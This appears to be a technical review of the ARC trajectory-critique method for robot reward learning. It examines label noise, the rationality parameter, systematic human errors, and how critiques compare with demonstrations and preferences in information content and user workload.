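Cui and Niekum tested noisy labels in 100 grids with 16 features. They first kept α at 100 and made 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels wrong. Then they kept the noise at 40 per cent and tried α values of 10, 20, 50 and 100. They report that lowering α can improve performance, but again show the size of the effect only in a graph.

Forty per cent noise is a severe test because a label that is wrong that often can provide at most 0.02 nats of information, compared with 0.693 for a reliable one. Even an ideal learner would need about 34 times as many labels. At 10 per cent noise, the limit is 0.37 nats.

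Lowering α helps because it reduces the effect of each mistaken label. Suppose a state has two actions, with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9 under the true reward, and a rival reward function swaps the two values. The teacher then labels the worse action good by mistake. At α = 100, this one label multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 22,000. At α = 10, it multiplies them by only 2.7, and one correct label cancels it out.

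Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality (α here, β in their paper) rises. In their simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it.

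A low α favours rewards that exaggerate the differences between actions, so someone with reliable labels has a reason not to set it too low. Cui and Niekum argue that a low α is safe with a perfect teacher because the true reward always remains a best fit, but this does not hold in general. In the two-action example with α = 10, a correct good label on the better action has a likelihood of 0.73 under the true reward, but 0.99 under a reward that puts the second action at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

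A lower α also doesn't match random flips, which affect terrible actions as often as slightly inferior ones. An explicit error rate ε would fit better. If p is ARC's original probability of a good label, the new probability is (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p). With ε = 0.4, a single label can shift the odds by at most a factor of 1.5.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating the parameter from each person's answers. They tell the person what reward to aim for, collect some feedback, and find the value that best explains it. In their study with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations that the researchers had deliberately made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The same procedure should work for critiques, although the study did not include them.

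### Mistakes with a pattern

Random errors tend to cancel out, but a person may make the same error repeatedly. In the two-action example at α = 10, ten labels with one error favour the true reward by about 3,000 to one. If the teacher mislabels the action every time, ten labels favour the wrong reward by 22,000 to one. Lowering α to 1 reduces this to 2.7 to one, but the odds still favour the wrong reward and grow with each additional wrong label.

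Cui and Niekum suggest setting α separately for each labelled action, based on how consistent the label is with other evidence. This could catch occasional mistakes, but it would help less with a teacher who always marks the way off the rug as bad, because those labels agree with one another.

Random flips also produce critiques that no attentive person would give. If the program flipped each action's label independently, 40 per cent noise would raise the number of segmentation points in a trajectory from a true count of two to about 3.4 on average. People marking segments are more likely to put a boundary in the wrong place or misjudge a whole segment, and the noise tests do not cover either mistake.

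Research on demonstrations shows how much the type of error can matter. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that knew a simulated person's type of irrationality with robots that always assumed the exponential model. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to consider. A robot that assumes the exponential model concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. A teacher with the same limitation could label the first steps towards the nearby reward good, and ARC would make the same mistake.

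Adjusting α only partly solves this. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted value helped when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but made no difference when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even where it helped, a robot with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small bias can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe. They also prove that if the action probabilities depend on the reward in a sufficiently regular way, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the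 robot's model of it, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. However, they give a simple navigation problem that breaks this regularity condition. Both theorems concern demonstrations.

Experiments with people are needed to learn how they err when they critique a trajectory. Cui and Niekum planned an in-depth study in which users would teach a mobile robot various tasks by segmenting and labelling its trajectories, and said they would first need to design an interface for it. A search found no report of that study.

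## Critiques compared with demonstrations and preferences

A person can critique a trajectory, demonstrate the task, choose the better of two trajectories, or give a whole trajectory one rating. The table compares these four formats for eight-step trajectories with four possible actions at each step.

| Format | What the person does | Possible answers | Ceiling | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
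| Demonstration | Performs the task | 65,536 | 16 bits | The person neglects something they care about |
| Preference | Watches two trajectories and picks the better one | 2 | 1 bit | Each trajectory is bad in a different place |
| Single rating | Watches one trajectory and calls it good or bad | 2 | 1 bit | One verdict covers mixed behaviour |
| Critique | Watches one trajectory and marks its good and bad segments | 256 | 8 bits | The person misplaces a boundary or applies the wrong standard |

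### How much one answer can convey

A yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit, or 0.693 nats. The 8-bit maximum for a critique applies if the labels can change after any step, but trajectories in Cui and Niekum's grids needed only two segmentation points on average. With at most two label changes, there are 58 possible critiques: 2 with no change, 14 with one and 42 with two. A critique can then convey at most about 5.9 bits.

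An answer reaches its ceiling only if the robot considers every answer equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. If the robot is already 90 per cent sure which of two trajectories a person prefers, the answer conveys 0.47 bits on average. The labels in a critique also convey overlapping information. In the earlier example with two equally likely rewards, three labels had a ceiling of 3 bits but an expected gain of 0.75 bits, since there was only 1 bit to learn. The figure for demonstrations is even less realistic, because a competent person would never consider most of the 65,536 action sequences.

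A critique makes better use of the person's viewing time than a preference does. To compare two trajectories, the person watches sixteen actions and conveys at most 1 bit, whereas a critique requires watching only eight actions.

### One rating or several

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically how much a robot can gain from several verdicts on one trajectory. The learner divides each trajectory of H steps into m equal segments and receives a thumbs up or down for each. The probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the segment's total reward. The paper measures regret, the total reward the learner loses over all its trajectories compared with the optimal policy.

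Their upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the result to rewards that are weighted sums of features, like those in Cui and Niekum's grids. Their lower bound also grows with √m, which offsets part of the benefit. For H = 8 and r_max = 1, the factors are:

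| Segments | exp(H·r_max/2m) | Multiplied by √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few divisions, because a long segment can have such a high total reward that the person almost always approves. A total of 8 gets a thumbs up 99.97 per cent of the time and a total of 7 does 99.91 per cent of the time, so the learner can hardly distinguish them. For totals of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 88 and 73 per cent.

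If the person reports each segment's total reward as a number, dividing the trajectory hardly helps. The learner gets more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the trajectory, and the two effects cancel out.

Unlike these models, ARC uses labels that concern whether actions are optimal, not how much reward a segment earns, and it lets the person choose the segment boundaries. Choosing the boundaries could favour critiques, because the person can keep good and bad behaviour separate. In the example of the cup and the rug, the fourth and fifth of eight actions are bad. Four equal segments would put the third action with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth, so two segments would mix good and bad behaviour.

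Liu and colleagues also analyse unequal segments, but the algorithm chooses them after seeing the trajectory. Equal segments give the best bound under the standard analysis and had the lowest regret in the experiments. It is still unknown whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. The theorems therefore support asking for more than one verdict per trajectory, but they do not cover boundaries chosen by a person.

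### Comparing two flawed trajectories

Cui and Niekum argue that preferences are difficult to give because two trajectories may be bad in different places. Suppose one takes the cup over a corner of the rug and the other passes too close to a laptop, and the robot could easily have avoided both mistakes. The person has to decide which mistake matters more. Their answer doesn't show the robot where either mistake occurred, but critiques of the two trajectories would.

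However, the preference shows which fault is worse. At a high α, ARC learns from a bad label that an action is suboptimal but not how bad it is, so it learns little from the two critiques about what to do when every route to the table crosses the rug or passes the laptop. To learn that from a critique, ARC would have to show a trajectory in which the robot faces this choice.

Giving a preference also requires less knowledge than judging whether an action is good under ARC's strict definition. Someone comparing two trajectories only has to know which is better, even if both are far from the best possible. In a 2021 survey, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Pallavi Koppol, Niekum and others point out that a robot learning from rankings need not assume that either option is optimal, so it can outperform its teacher.

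The survey also describes a weakness of preferences. If a robot proposes two equally bad ways to grasp an object, the person may struggle to choose and cannot indicate a good grasp. Allowing the person to call the options equal would help, and would raise the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. But the robot still would not learn that both grasps are bad, as it would from a critique.

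### Whether people apply a fixed standard

ARC assumes that whether an action deserves a good label depends only on the state and the true reward. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback also depends on how the learner has behaved before.

The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. Participants learned at the start that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. The dog then behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green cells but is longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings of the first step in the third episode.

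| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

By ARC's definition, this step should be bad in all three groups because it starts an unnecessarily long route. On average, people who had seen alright or good behaviour rated it bad, while those who had seen bad behaviour rewarded the improvement. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points, so earlier behaviour was not the only influence.

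MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are calculated for the learner's current policy and V(s) is the reward the learner can expect from state s. Suppose that actions A to D are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in the earlier state, and that the robot already acts optimally everywhere else. While the robot nearly always chooses C, B has an advantage of 0.4 and receives praise. Once the robot has learned to choose A, B has an advantage of −0.1 and receives criticism.

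ARC keeps every label, which could be a problem if a person's standards change. If the first trajectories are poor, the person may label mediocre actions good, and those labels still count after the person has become stricter. A likelihood based on the advantage would model such a person better, but the robot would need to know what behaviour the person was comparing each action with. ARC's trajectories come from different sampled rewards, so they may not give the person a consistent impression of how well the robot is doing.

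However, the experiment did not test ARC's instructions. Participants rated single steps as they happened, and nobody told them to approve only optimal actions. Clear instructions might reduce the effect. A study of critiques could test this by showing people the same trajectory after good trajectories and after bad ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. They used it to train five behaviours on a physical TurtleBot robot. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether people give feedback about the policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, so it depends less on correctly guessing which type people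 are giving.

Live feedback also arrives late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The TurtleBot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the delay spans 6 to 24 actions. A critique interface can largely avoid this delay by letting the person pause and replay the trajectory before placing a boundary.

### What people find demanding

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four classes of interaction in a study with 144 participants. Half worked on a simulated lunar lander and half on image captions. Everyone tried all four classes, in varying orders, with five questions in each.

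In the lander task, participants flew the lander with four keyboard controls for "Showing". For "Categorizing", they gave a video of a landing attempt a thumbs up or down, and for "Sorting", they chose the better of two videos. For "Evaluating", the class in which the researchers place critiques, they used a two-ended slider to select the best portion of a video. In the caption task, they instead selected the parts of an image that best justified a caption.

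Participants rated Evaluating as the most mentally demanding, most frustrating, most needlessly complex and hardest to use in both tasks. It also took the longest and ranked last in preference among the four methods. For the lander task, participants ranked Showing first, followed by Sorting and Categorizing.

Koppol and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, so the table gives some calculated from their test statistics. For response time, it gives partial eta squared, the share of variation due to interaction type after removing differences between participants. The other rows give Kendall's W, which is 0 if participants' ratings show no common order and 1 if everyone orders the four interaction types identically.

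| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in individual answers | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Needless complexity | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Ease of use | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Frustration | 0.13 | 0.24 |

These numbers describe differences among all four types, not just between Evaluating and the rest. The effects were smaller for the lander, the task closer to ARC. The low W values mean many people had an order that differed from the average.

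For mental effort, the paper reports chi-squared values close to zero with p-values below 0.001, which is impossible. The numbers given as chi-squared are probably the p-values. If so, W is about 0.29 for the lander and 0.32 for captions.

A second measure of mental effort does not support the ratings. During each task, participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions were supposed to indicate a heavier mental load. Participants did not react significantly more slowly during Evaluating than during the other types in the lander task, and they reacted fastest during Evaluating in the caption task. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on Evaluating and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle.

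Choosing the best portion is also a different task from marking everything good or bad. Half the lander videos showed failures, and participants still had to pick a best portion, whereas in a critique they could have marked the whole trajectory bad. However, a full critique can require more boundaries. The study therefore gives a reason to expect critiques to be demanding, but it doesn't measure how demanding ARC's version would be.

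Showing may not be as easy with robots either, because guiding a robot arm by hand is much harder than flying a lander with four keys. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares preference queries with demonstrations of this kind, using separate groups of 12 people. Average physical demand on a standard workload questionnaire was 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for preferences, and there was no evidence that they required more mental effort.

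The demonstrations in that comparison came from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which also shows how demonstrations can mislead. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or overlooked it. In a study with a real Franka arm, the researchers added new demonstrations to an initial set and measured the change in the quality of the learned reward on a normalised scale. Quality fell by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's current behaviour. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Part of that gain may come from the learning method, which gave extra weight to the named feature only in this condition.

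Watching the robot did not help people give better demonstrations, even though they knew all the objectives. Critiquing requires less of people, since they only have to judge what the robot did, not work out what it has misunderstood. But someone who overlooks the laptop while demonstrating may also overlook it while critiquing and label the segment good. ARC could use the same remedy by naming the features it is most uncertain about when it presents a trajectory.

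Neither robot study included critiques, and no robot study with real users from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared them directly with demonstrations or preferences. In their 2021 survey, Cui and colleagues noted that nobody had directly studied how differences in workload and usability affect what a robot learns. They accepted that rating segments provides denser feedback than rating a whole trajectory once, but warned that a tiring format can reduce the quality and quantity of the data. They called for a measure of the burden on teachers that applies to every format, which Cui and Niekum's count of segmentation points and demonstrations did not provide. They also suggested that a task may have no single best format and that a combination could work better.

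### Letting the robot choose the format

In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), a robot chooses for each query whether to ask for a demonstration, a preference, a correction to a proposed trajectory, or a good-or-bad rating of a whole trajectory. It finds the query with the highest expected information gain in each format, then picks the best of these, optionally adjusting for the burden of each format.

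They tested it on four simulated problems with teachers that always gave the best available answer. When the robot ignored the cost of queries, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences. In a problem without demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries and preferences after that. On average across the problems, it learned better than robots restricted to one format or to a fixed sequence of demonstrations and preferences. The advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same state, because repeated demonstrations from one state are nearly identical.

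When a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a preference 10 and a rating 5, the robot asked for more ratings. The researchers chose these costs as an example, without measuring anyone's effort. Their formula divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, which reduces the influence of cost differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, but needs to provide only 1.86 times as much information to be chosen. Multiplying all the costs by ten would lower this to 1.35 times, although the relative costs would be the same. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this dependence on the unit.

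INQUIRE does not test ARC's critiques, because its ratings always cover whole trajectories. But an implementer could add critiques as a fifth feedback format by using ARC's likelihood to score the 256 possible critiques of an eight-step trajectory.

Accounting for mistakes would be harder. Fitzgerald and colleagues use the same rationality parameter for every format, but point out that errors have different consequences. An imperfect demonstration may still complete the task, while a mistaken rating conveys the opposite of what the person meant. A wrong label in a critique conveys the opposite for every action in the segment, so a robot that assumes all formats are equally reliable could ask for critiques too often. To compare the formats fairly, an implementer would have to measure how often people make mistakes in each.
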